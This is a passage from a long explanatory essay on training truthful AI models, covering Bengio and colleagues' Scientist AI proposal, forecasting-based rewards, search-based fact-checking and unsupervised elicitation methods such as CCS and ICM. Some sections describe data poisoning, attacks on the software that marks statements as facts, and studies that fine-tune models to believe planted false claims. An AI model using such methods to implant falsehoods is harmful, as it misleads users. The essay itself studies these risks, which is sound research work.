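To give the model that practice, Bengio and colleagues add a requirement. Whenever a record states that a source S asserted X, the model must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. "X is true" is then a latent variable, because no record shows whether it holds. Training on a single record, such as an advertisement for a drug, would go roughly like this:

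1. A component called the *Explainer* proposes statements that might explain the advertisement, such as "the company wants to sell the drug". It has to include "the drug works".
2. The main model, called the *Predictor*, estimates how likely each of those statements is to be true.
3. The training procedure adjusts the Predictor so that its estimates fit the records and one another.
4. After training, a user asks in factual syntax whether the drug works, rather than asking what the company would say about it.

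In the simplest case, with only one explanation to consider, the probability of the record is

P(S says X) = P(S says X | X is true) × P(X is true) + P(S says X | X is false) × P(X is false).

Once S has made the statement, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that X is true by

P(S says X | X is true) / P(S says X | X is false).

If the company would advertise the drug as effective whether or not it worked, this ratio is 1, so the advertisement doesn't change the odds. If a regulator is nine times as likely to approve the drug when it works as when it doesn't, approval raises the probability that it works from 50% to 90%.

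The full design is meant to do this for an entire dataset at once. The goal is to estimate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability an ideal reasoner would assign to a statement after starting with a *prior* (a set of initial probabilities) and considering every record. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large dataset, so the Predictor approximates it.

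Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects those answers will have. They accept that an honest answer can be mistaken, for instance because the data are poor. So they aim for honesty first, and for truthfulness only as far as the evidence allows.

### The flat-earth example in numbers

The Flat Earth Society's website explains gravity by claiming that the earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, which would make dropped objects seem to fall. Bengio and colleagues use this as an example of a communication act but give no probabilities, so the numbers below are made up for illustration.

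A 50% chance that the claim is true is a very generous starting point. The Society would almost certainly publish the claim either way, say with a probability of 95% if it is true and 90% if it is false. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so reading the website raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 51%.

Now suppose the data also includes measurements in factual syntax. Gravity meters measure about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, but a flat disc that accelerated upwards as one piece would give the same reading everywhere. Assume such a difference has a 90% chance of appearing in the records if the claim is false, and a 0.1% chance if it is true, since faulty instruments could produce it. The odds of the claim then fall by a factor of 900, and its probability drops to about 0.12%.

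In this example the Society's statement is weak evidence, because the Society would have made it whether or not it was true. The model would have to infer this by comparing the Society's other claims with better evidence. It has to estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of the claims together, as Dong and colleagues did to score web pages. Factual records establish whether some statements are true, which helps to rule out the reversed solution that can arise with Dawid and Skene's method. But they help only with sources that make claims about things somebody has measured.

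Copying can still distort the result. Suppose 1,000 other websites repeat the Society's claim. If the model treats each one as separate evidence with a ratio of 0.95/0.90, they multiply the odds by about 3 × 10²³, which easily outweighs the measurements. They add almost nothing if the model recognises them as copies. Recording the source and date of each statement helps the model find copies, but isn't enough on its own.

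The approach is most attractive for errors that many people share. Most colds go away within a week or so, and people who take antibiotics often credit the tablets. They would therefore say that antibiotics cure colds whether or not it was true. A model that found this explanation could reject the myth even if most people in its data repeated it, especially if the data also included clinical trials. A classifier trained on those people's truth labels would label the myth true.

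The leeches example is less encouraging. Sixteenth-century data would contain many recommendations of leeches and no clinical trials. If a model had learned from other subjects that physicians were nine times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one, it would reasonably apply the same ratio to their claims about leeches. Its answer would then match its own estimate of the truth, but the estimate would be wrong.

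### Opinions, and subjects with few measurements

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization takes sides in philosophy, because a developer must assume either that moral claims can be true or that they can't. They reply that recording communication acts avoids the question, since everybody can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think about moral truth.

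Recording who made a moral statement is a good way to store it, but it doesn't settle how the Predictor should answer someone who asks in factual syntax whether torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy claims to statements with a definite truth value. They add that a Scientist AI, like a human scientist, is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth.

They also discuss whether factual syntax would work outside science and mathematics, where nearly all the records would be communication acts. Their answer is the requirement that "X is true" must help explain why somebody said X, which makes the model estimate the truth of ordinary claims throughout training. Whether those estimates are any good depends on two assumptions:

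- **Assumption 4.10** is that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually include facts about the world. Beliefs generally have causes in the world, and a single fact can explain statements by many people in many contexts.
- **Assumption 4.11** is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will understand statements in factual syntax in the way people intend them.

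Bengio and colleagues describe these as premises that developers should test, not as results they have proved.

The second assumption seems more doubtful. The training requirement makes the model give a probability to the words "the drug works", but it doesn't ensure that the model uses those words to mean that the drug works. The model might use them to mean "people generally believe that the drug works", and widespread belief could also explain why so many people say it. A user who asked in factual syntax would then be told what people generally believe.

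Bengio and colleagues argue that such a private meaning would fit the data badly, because the same words have to make sense in paraphrases, translations, contradictions, deductions and measurements, and the intended meaning is the simplest one that works in all of them. This is fairly convincing for the shape of the earth, since popular belief doesn't predict the readings on a gravity meter, but less convincing for whether a minister lied in a private meeting a century ago. There are no measurements to explain in that case, so "historians believe that he lied" might account for the records about as well as "he lied".

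After his talk, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might turn out to be hardest. He said it was the risk that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments for why this wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested designing tests for it.

The paper proposes some of those tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim in both formats, translate or rephrase it, and check that the model doesn't accept contradictory statements. They could focus on subjects that appear in training mostly as communication acts. For example, a model should answer very differently when asked whether antibiotics cure colds and when asked whether many people would say they do.

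Nobody could build a Scientist AI from the paper alone. It gives only a set of requirements for contextualization, without a finished algorithm, and reports no experiments. The Predictor must also learn only from contextualized data, so it can't start from an existing language model, which would make it expensive to build. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, which is to fine-tune an existing model on contextualized data and see whether its reasoning and safety improve.

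### Someone still decides what counts as a fact

A developer who uses communication acts doesn't need to decide whether the Flat Earth Society is right. But someone still has to decide which statements to write in factual syntax. The Bayesian posterior treats every factual record as certain, so if a developer files a false statement as a fact, no evidence can lower its probability.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. Suppose the developer in the flat-earth example files the gravity readings as statements by the laboratories that took them. The model assigns a 1% chance that the laboratories invented the readings, and invented readings would show the same difference half the time. The readings now count against the flat-earth claim by about 150 to 1 instead of 900 to 1, so the claim's probability is 0.7% instead of 0.12%. Readings from a few more independent laboratories would make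 up for the weaker evidence. The rule of using a communication act when in doubt is therefore sensible.

A developer can easily stretch factual syntax too far, as the paper's own example shows. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact that belongs in factual syntax. The statement is true, but it is a conclusion astronomers drew from many measurements, not a single measurement, the output of a program or a mathematical theorem. Elsewhere the paper treats scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model can weigh them against rival theories without having to accept the current consensus. If a developer had entered well-established science as fact in the sixteenth century, the data would have included "The Sun orbits the Earth", and the model could never have corrected it.

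Even measurements usually reach a developer as somebody's report. A physician's notebook might record that a patient's fever fell two days after treatment with leeches. The developer has to decide whether that is a measurement or only something the physician wrote. An accurate entry could still mislead if the physician wrote down the recoveries and left out the deaths. The paper's mathematical model includes variables that represent which statements ended up in the dataset, so in principle the Predictor could allow for selective recording, but it would need some evidence of the selection.

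The developer needs much less authority than the standard objection supposes, because they only have to judge instruments, programs and proofs, not every disputed claim on the internet. Outsiders can check many of those judgements by rerunning a program or repeating a measurement. In the paper, the Predictor estimates from the data how reliable other sources are, using the recorded author, place and date. But whoever runs the conversion still decides which statements to treat as certain.

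### Poisoned data

At the talk, an audience member pointed out that an attacker who knew about the method could plant false material in the training data, and asked how the developer could tell what was true when so much text comes from the internet.

Bengio answered that the developer would use factual syntax only for data known to be true, and would otherwise record that a website contained a statement on a certain date. The developer would also have to secure the collection process to make sure that a page came from the site named in the record. He added that many poisoning attacks work because current models confuse data with instructions. If a web page contains an instruction, a Scientist AI should learn only that somebody wrote it.

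Recording who said something works well against an attacker who plants a single false page, because the page becomes good evidence that somebody wrote the claim but only weak evidence that the claim is true. It works less well against someone who sets up 1,000 websites that seem independent, because the model would have to detect the connection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out attacks that systematically change the training data, or attacks on the software that assigns the formats. Attacking that software would be especially useful, because it could give a lie the format used for facts, which the model takes as true.

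### Does the model report what it believes?

When Friedl and colleagues wrote that their results also cover Scientist AI, they were referring to an earlier version from 2025. Bengio and colleagues claim that the newer design solves part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and admit that it doesn't solve all of it. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, and the two positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

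Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no record of whether the sun was shining, so they can't reward the model for correct answers about sunshine. They can only hope it will go on answering honestly when asked about something they never checked.

In Scientist AI, the statement "the sun was shining" would get its meaning from its words. Bengio explained that in older statistical models, a variable gets its meaning only from the examples of its values that the developer supplies. His variables are described in ordinary language, so a model that has learned what "sun" and "shining" mean in other sentences should understand this one too. The developers still can't check the answer, but they have a reason to expect the model to interpret the statement correctly.

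Friedl and colleagues' first theorem covers labellers whose mistakes the model can learn to predict. In Scientist AI, nobody grades the model's answers about latent claims, so the model has no labeller's verdicts to imitate. But false statements in factual syntax could have much the same effect, because training would reward the model for agreeing with them.

Their second theorem assumes that training could produce any model that does well on the training data, including one that gives popular opinion when asked for facts. Bengio and colleagues in effect reject that assumption, because they expect training to prefer the intended meaning as the simpler explanation of the data. The theorem doesn't cover training with such a preference, so it doesn't show that they are wrong, but they haven't shown that real training has this preference.

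Bengio and colleagues also concede that the model could have knowledge it never puts into words. The Explainer has to state its explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor checks each step, so a developer can inspect the stated reasoning. But a process hidden in the network might still produce sensible explanations while giving misleading answers about safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process would need to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that extremely few of the models training could reach would have that pattern of errors.

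In the talk, Bengio made the more modest claim that the model might fail to reveal something it knows, but that people could trust it when it was confident. Bengio and colleagues prove a precise version of this in the paper. With enough training, it becomes vanishingly rare in use for the Predictor to give a probability above 95% when the ideal posterior is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers get ever closer to the posterior, which is most of what a sceptic would doubt. The posterior can also be confidently wrong, as it might be about leeches.

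### Do models respond to tags in their training text?

Both Trott's proposal and contextualization need a model to treat the same sentence differently depending on the mark attached to it. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested a method very close to Trott's tokens in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Automatic scoring programs checked passages for faults such as offensive language, personal details and badly formatted code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each passage during pretraining. They then had the model write after a "good" token. The method reduced faulty text by up to a factor of ten, with little or no loss of ability on other tasks.

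So models can learn what a tag means and write accordingly. But a model can usually recognise an insult or badly formatted code from the passage alone, whereas a false date looks just like a true one. Truth labels could therefore work much less well.

A model might also learn which tags to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of well-known people with random strings. They trained models on definitions of who each string stood for and on questions and answers about the people. Each definition had one of two meaningless tags, depending on whether it agreed with the answers. The researchers then trained the models on new tagged definitions without questions. The models made more use of the new definitions with the reliable tag, although nobody had told them what either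 tag meant.

This is encouraging for communication acts, because the models learned, without being told, which kind of source to treat as reliable. But the task was easier than the real one because each tag was consistently reliable or unreliable, whereas a newspaper may be reliable about football but not about medicine.

Results are less encouraging when a source has no such record. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how to make a model accept a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, then fine-tuned the model Llama 3.3 70B on them. For most of their 24 claims, the fine-tuned model used the falsehood in related tasks and defended it when challenged. This worked less reliably for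 claims that contradicted basic science.

They also varied how credible the documents looked. One version named only real, well-known people and institutions, another used invented but believable ones, and a third mentioned none. This made no real difference to how far the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

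The contrast with the random tags probably comes from the data. Slocum and colleagues gave the model thousands of documents that all agreed. None showed a prestigious source being right where an obscure one was wrong, so the model could not learn from them which sources were more reliable.

Marking a document "false" might not stop a model from picking up its claims. To predict the document's text, the model has to learn its content, and that could influence its answers elsewhere. That would be a problem for Trott's scheme, which leaves text marked "false" in the training data. Adding "the Flat Earth Society stated that" to ordinary training text carries a similar risk, because learning to predict the rest of the sentence might teach the model the claim as well as the attribution. Scientist AI might avoid this because it would be trained on a different objective, but a developer would have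 to test that.

With enough training, a model can learn to obey a tag quite thoroughly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a single model that would accept any claim a researcher put in a special "facts" tag. Such a model would be useful for safety tests, in which researchers sometimes need a model to believe something false about its situation. They took the following steps:

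1. They had a language model invent about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, and write a few hundred documents for each that treated it as true.
2. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to predict each document when the matching fact appeared in the tag. They included some true facts as well, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood.
3. They put new false facts in the tag and tested whether the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from.

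On simple questions, the original model passed this test 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt, much as a communication act would. The trained model more often presented the fact as its own knowledge and sometimes invented supporting evidence.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the trained model internally represented the facts as false. They translated the model's internal activity into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much less often than in the original model, and no more often than when a model recalled true facts. However, the trained model gave way more easily when users challenged it than models that had each learned a single false fact from documents. It was also weaker on events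 after its original training data ended.

The tag worked because every training document was consistent with it, so training didn't teach the model to check it. Factual syntax would probably have a similar effect if the developer never allowed any doubt about the records. A model that had learned to accept whatever appeared in that format would also accept false statements, so an attacker who could write in the format could get false claims accepted without arguing for them.

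Developers could also attach a source to each label. "A labeller marked this claim true in March" is a communication act, and it remains correct even if the labeller was wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the model learns from evaluations of varying quality and is told how good each one is. Developers then ask the trained model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, hoping to draw out knowledge that ordinary evaluators couldn't have checked.

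Whether that works for a shared error depends on whether more qualified evaluators make the error less often. Suppose that 70% of untrained labellers, 30% of nurses and 5% of doctors believe that antibiotics cure colds. A model that follows the trend should predict that an ideal evaluator would reject the myth. But if sixteenth-century physicians believed in leeches more than their patients did, following the trend would lead the model to recommend leeches even more strongly.

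## Can truth labels come from something other than human judgement?

If every available evaluator believes that leeches cure fevers, no way of combining their opinions will label the claim false. The correct label has to come from a source that doesn't depend on what the evaluators believe. Developers have tried three: outcomes, such as a checked proof or an event that has since happened; models that look claims up with a search engine; and the consistency of a model's own judgements. Outcomes are the most trustworthy but cover the fewest subjects.

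### Proofs and programs

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules. Unless the program has a bug, an accepted proof means that the formal statement follows from the assumptions, even if every mathematician expected the opposite.

But someone has to translate the theorem into the formal language, and the proof assistant can't check that the translation matches what they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to state the famous unproved conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "every even prime number greater than 2" by mistake. No such number exists, so the statement has no exceptions, and the assistant will accept a very short proof. If the conjecture is then labelled "proved", the label is wrong, because the proof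 only covers the statement she wrote by mistake.

Testing computer programs has the same weakness. A developer can run a sorting program on the list 3, 1, 2 and confirm that it returns 1, 2, 3, but a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also pass. More tests would catch that program, but they would miss one that fails only on repeated numbers unless someone included a list with repeats. The developer can safely label "This program passed these ten tests" as true and put it in what Bengio and colleagues call factual syntax, but "This program sorts lists" goes beyond what the tests established. Checking answers against a key written by experts instead would carry any mistakes in the key into the labels.

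Proof checkers and software tests probably provide the best truth labels available in mathematics and software, but hardly any disputed claim in other fields can be written as a theorem or a test.

### Forecasts that resolve

Forecasts cover a wider range of topics. Nobody knows the answer to a question about next month's election yet, but the result will supply the label once the votes are counted. *Prediction markets* such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, generate thousands of these questions, and the market price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

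Developers can check a model's predictions without waiting for new events by using events that happened after its training ended, such as last month's events for a model that finished training last year. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that some resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining text. The model would then be recalling the answer rather than predicting it, so the survey recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

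Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Researchers also measure *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. If events given a 70% probability happen 60% of the time, the gap at 70% is 10 percentage points.

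*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were known. The best training method gave a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 0.067 on 1,265 new Polymarket questions. An ensemble of seven such models was more accurate than OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but no model matched the people betting on the market.

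Existing prediction markets supply too few questions for larger training runs, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Their sample question, made in the same way from a later article, is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Heavy filtering left 52,183 questions, which they used to train a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, though some larger models gave the right answer more often.

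The reward mattered a great deal. The model gave an answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right. Under their version of the Brier score, it earned 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

2*pq* − *q*²,

which is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The rule rewards honest probabilities, but it pays very little for long shots. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, hardly more than no guess at all. Models trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, which raises the expected reward to *p* + *p*², or 0.0525 for the same guess. The best *q* is still *p*, so the model gains by guessing but not by exaggerating its confidence. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

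Rewarding only right answers produced stated probabilities that scored below zero on average, whereas a model that always stated 0% would score zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards also damaged calibration outside forecasting, and that adding a proper scoring rule improved it. Chandak and colleagues also found that training a model on forecasting improved its calibration on SimpleQA and on two sets of science and reasoning questions. This is the most useful result here for truthfulness, because it suggests that a model can learn how confident to be from subjects with clear outcomes and apply that to other subjects.

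Some claims in this literature are less well supported. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions to search for its own evidence, and reports that it beat four leading commercial models. It led three of them by 0.019 to 0.032, but its score of 0.254 (lower is better) was effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 on 265 test questions. It also scored slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, and far worse than the market's 0.189. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues had left out those on which the market was already nearly certain, but a score worse than that of a constant 50% does not show that the model can forecast them.

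The evidence on calibration is better, with calibration error falling from 0.185 to 0.128 after training. The comparison is still a little uneven, because it covers only the questions each model answered, and the untrained model answered just 79% of the questions.

### How people come back in

Even when an event is beyond anyone's control, somebody has to decide what counts as the event. One of Afifi and colleagues' questions was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The label could depend on whether a phone call or talks between envoys would count, which whoever wrote the question has to spell out in its *resolution criteria*. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes another forecasting system, whose agents are instructed to read these criteria exactly because "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning".

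Writing good questions is difficult for models too. Of the roughly 745,000 candidates in Chandak and colleagues' project, a second model rejected 60%, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. More than 40% of the questions it then selected contained their own answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered questions, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

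The developer also learns the outcomes from reports. In the example about Ukraine, the criteria name the parliament's official announcement as the "source of truth", and the label came from a newspaper's live blog. The announcement's authority is very limited, since it covers a single question, everybody knows about it in advance, and anyone can compare the label with it. Late reports are a greater danger, because a question about a discovery may "resolve" weeks after other newspapers have printed the answer.

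Even a perfectly recorded outcome is a poor guide to whether a single forecast was sensible. The test with the question about Iran was set in June 2026, but partway through its research the model still listed what Trump would do if elected in 2024 as uncertain. It eventually gave a 20% probability that a meeting would take place. None did, so its squared error was only 0.04, which would have earned 0.96 points out of a possible 1 under the training rule. Over thousands of questions, luck of this kind mostly averages out. Chandak and colleagues preferred questions with many possible answers partly because bad reasoning is much less likely to produce the right one.

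Comparing forecasts with the market price instead of the outcome reduces the role of luck, because a price is less noisy than a single yes or no. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than Claude Sonnet 3.5 by this measure. But a price reflects what traders believe, so if most of them make the same mistake, a forecast that repeats it will be scored as correct.

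Forecasts could have helped the sixteenth-century physicians if they had asked the right question. The answer to "Will this patient recover after treatment with leeches?" would usually have been "yes", because many fevers pass on their own, and a model trained on such questions might well have learned to label "leeches work" as true. Asking "Will more of the next 100 patients recover with leeches than of the next 100 without?" would have exposed the error, provided that the physicians chose who got leeches at random. The labels for both questions would have come from what happened to the patients, and both would have been correct.

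Many true and false statements never become forecasts. Politics accounted for 40% of Afifi and colleagues' training questions, and cryptocurrencies or finance for 34%, because those are the subjects people bet on. Chandak and colleagues' questions cover whatever newspapers report, and the answers are mostly names and places. Future events will not settle some claims about the past, such as what a minister said in private a century ago.

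### Models that check claims with a search engine

A developer can have a model fact-check claims about the past. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Like FActScore, it splits a long answer into single claims, but it checks them with Google Search instead of one chosen source. A language model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and sets aside any irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model writes search queries, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

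The researchers compared SAFE with crowdworkers who had already labelled about 16,000 claims as "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant", and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then investigated 100 randomly chosen disagreements themselves. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases, with the crowdworkers in 19 and with neither in 5. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

The test was partly a comparison of two sources, so it doesn't show that SAFE is a better judge than people in general. The crowdworkers had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the web with Google. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention would count against the crowdworkers even if they had followed their instructions perfectly.

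The recheck also put no upper limit on SAFE's errors. If the 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong about 24% of the disputed claims, which were 28% of the total, so these errors amounted to nearly 7% of all claims. Nobody rechecked the other 72%, where SAFE agreed with the crowdworkers and any mistake would be one that both had made.

Claims that real people argue about have proved harder for such systems. In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, a system scored a point only if it gave the right verdict on a real political or viral claim and found adequate evidence. The winner scored 63%. In 2025, the organisers allowed only freely available models that could run on a single graphics card and take at most a minute per claim, and the winner scored 33%. They also changed how they judged evidence, so the lower score doesn't mean that systems got worse. Both results predate the current generation of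 models, which would probably do better. The specialists in the 2026 DeepFact experiment benefited from reading an AI checker's evidence, although they and the checker missed some of the same errors.

Developers already rely on these checkers to build other datasets. To prepare their test set, Chandak and colleagues gave 1,000 generated questions to Grok 4.1 Fast with a search tool. It answered 85% correctly. They dropped the other 15% as possibly unanswerable and reviewed the remaining questions by hand. Grok probably got some answerable questions wrong, so the filter favours facts that are easy to find online.

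A search engine can only return what people have written. That is good enough for checking claims about antibiotics and colds, because health agencies have published a lot of clear advice that a sensible checker will find. But a search of sixteenth-century medical writing would have found plenty of support for leeches. The checker's verdict is therefore a label only for whether written sources support the claim, and a developer should store it with its source and date. Models also often share mistakes, so a checker may accept a claim because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

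### What a model's consistency can reveal

The last approach relies on what the model has already learned, without outside evidence. A model trained on much of the internet has probably learned a lot about which statements are true, even if its outputs don't always reflect this. True statements don't contradict one another, so a developer might find the model's knowledge by looking for a consistent set of judgements.

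Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *Contrast-Consistent Search*, or CCS, in 2022. They took a question, appended "yes" to make one statement and "no" to make another, and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They then trained a probe to turn that activity into a probability of being true. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, its loss is

[*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)]² + [min(*p*₁, *p*₂)]².

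The formula uses no labels. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

Features other than truth can also make this loss small. A probe would have a loss of exactly zero if it gave a probability of 1 to the statement in each pair that a certain professor agreed with, and 0 to the other. A probe that reversed every correct verdict would also have zero loss, the same ambiguity that affects Dawid and Skene's method. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that when the prompt mentions a character's opinion, CCS can learn to detect agreement with that character instead of correctness.

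### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduce *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), a method that searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and are each easy to predict from the others.

To measure this *mutual predictability*, they hide one statement's label, show the model all the other statements with their labels, and see what probability the model gives the hidden label. They do this for every statement and add up the logarithms:

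*M* = Σ log P(label of statement *i* | statement *i* and all the other labelled statements).

High values of *M* mean that the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises. One such rule is to mark everything "true", so Wen and colleagues also count *C*, the number of contradictions. For maths problems, two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The total score is

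*U* = α*M* − *C*,

where α is a weight, usually 50 at the start.

The paper illustrates this with four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, and the same two comparisons between writing correct code and cheating on the tests. The consistency rule requires one "true" and one "false" in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them follow no obvious rule, since they label either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code as the more harmless options. Of the other two, the one that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless is far more natural for the model, so it scores highest.

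A dataset of 1,000 statements has 2^1000 possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM searches for a good one like this:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another statement, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the best, even if this means changing the old label.
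4. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, keep it anyway with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every statement has a label, then train the model on the result.

Keeping some changes that lower the score helps the search escape from a poor start. At first, the search keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5 points, but by the 256th step it keeps only about 4%. The repairs in step 3 are necessary because *C* has so little effect on the score. With α at 50, halving the probability of a single label lowers the score by about 35 points, whereas a contradiction lowers it by one or two.

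Wen and colleagues compared models trained or prompted with different labels. The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples. "Reference labels" are the labels counted as correct in the benchmark, and the CCS figures come from probes.

| Task | Reference labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
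| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the model evidently had knowledge that human labels couldn't have taught it. ICM's advantage on Alpaca is harder to interpret, because the test counts the majority view of four people as correct, while each training label came from one person. ICM may have been better than a single labeller at predicting what most labellers prefer, and that wouldn't make it independent of human judgement.

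The researchers also used ICM on a larger scale, to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its reward model was trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of answers. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one whose reward model was trained on the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from one of the company's reward models, so they measure how highly that model rated the answers rather than whether they were true.

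### Doubts about the results

A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports trouble getting ICM to work with the published code and the settings that Wen and colleagues had used. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct labels couldn't have known to stop at 75%.

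They also think the TruthfulQA result may be too high. In the code, two answers to a question could share a label only if their correct labels matched. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, one of them absurd. Once the model labels the absurd one false, the rule forces it to label the other two false, even if it would otherwise have labelled them true. The rule therefore gives the method information about the correct labels, which it is supposed to work without.

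Much simpler methods came close to ICM. One was *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some examples, then reads those labels as it labels the examples again. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label worked nearly as well as showing it several with correct ones. The model apparently benefited more from seeing the task's format than from learning the answers. With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels added roughly another 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed. Nobody has tested whether ICM would keep up with correct labels at that scale.

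### Three harder tests

Canavan and colleagues suspected that the usual datasets were too easy for these methods, so they built harder ones. They tested CCS, several other probes, and bootstrapping, which they used as a stand-in for ICM because it needs less compute. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled examples, which were simple size comparisons. Since they didn't run ICM itself, their results are strong but indirect evidence about it.

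Labelling methods can pick up a feature that is more prominent than truth. In one test, models were given pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, with an added sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the two at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra exclamation marks usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model. When the prompt explicitly asked whether political statements from PolitiFact were factually correct, all but one family of methods still produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

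Real datasets may be unbalanced, with very few examples of what a developer is looking for. The researchers tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly installed malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them got above 0.75. The probe trained on easy comparisons instead of the unbalanced data reached 0.87 with a large model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. On the maths data, however, CCS did as well as usual, or better, when every training solution was wrong, though it did much worse when every one was right.

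**Questions without a factual answer.** Researchers mixed maths solutions with statements about what the law should be on guns or other political subjects. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the opinions a score near the middle. If it did this perfectly, the maths would account for nearly all the spread in its scores. If it were equally confident about both, the maths would account for 50%. No method without correct labels for the task reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

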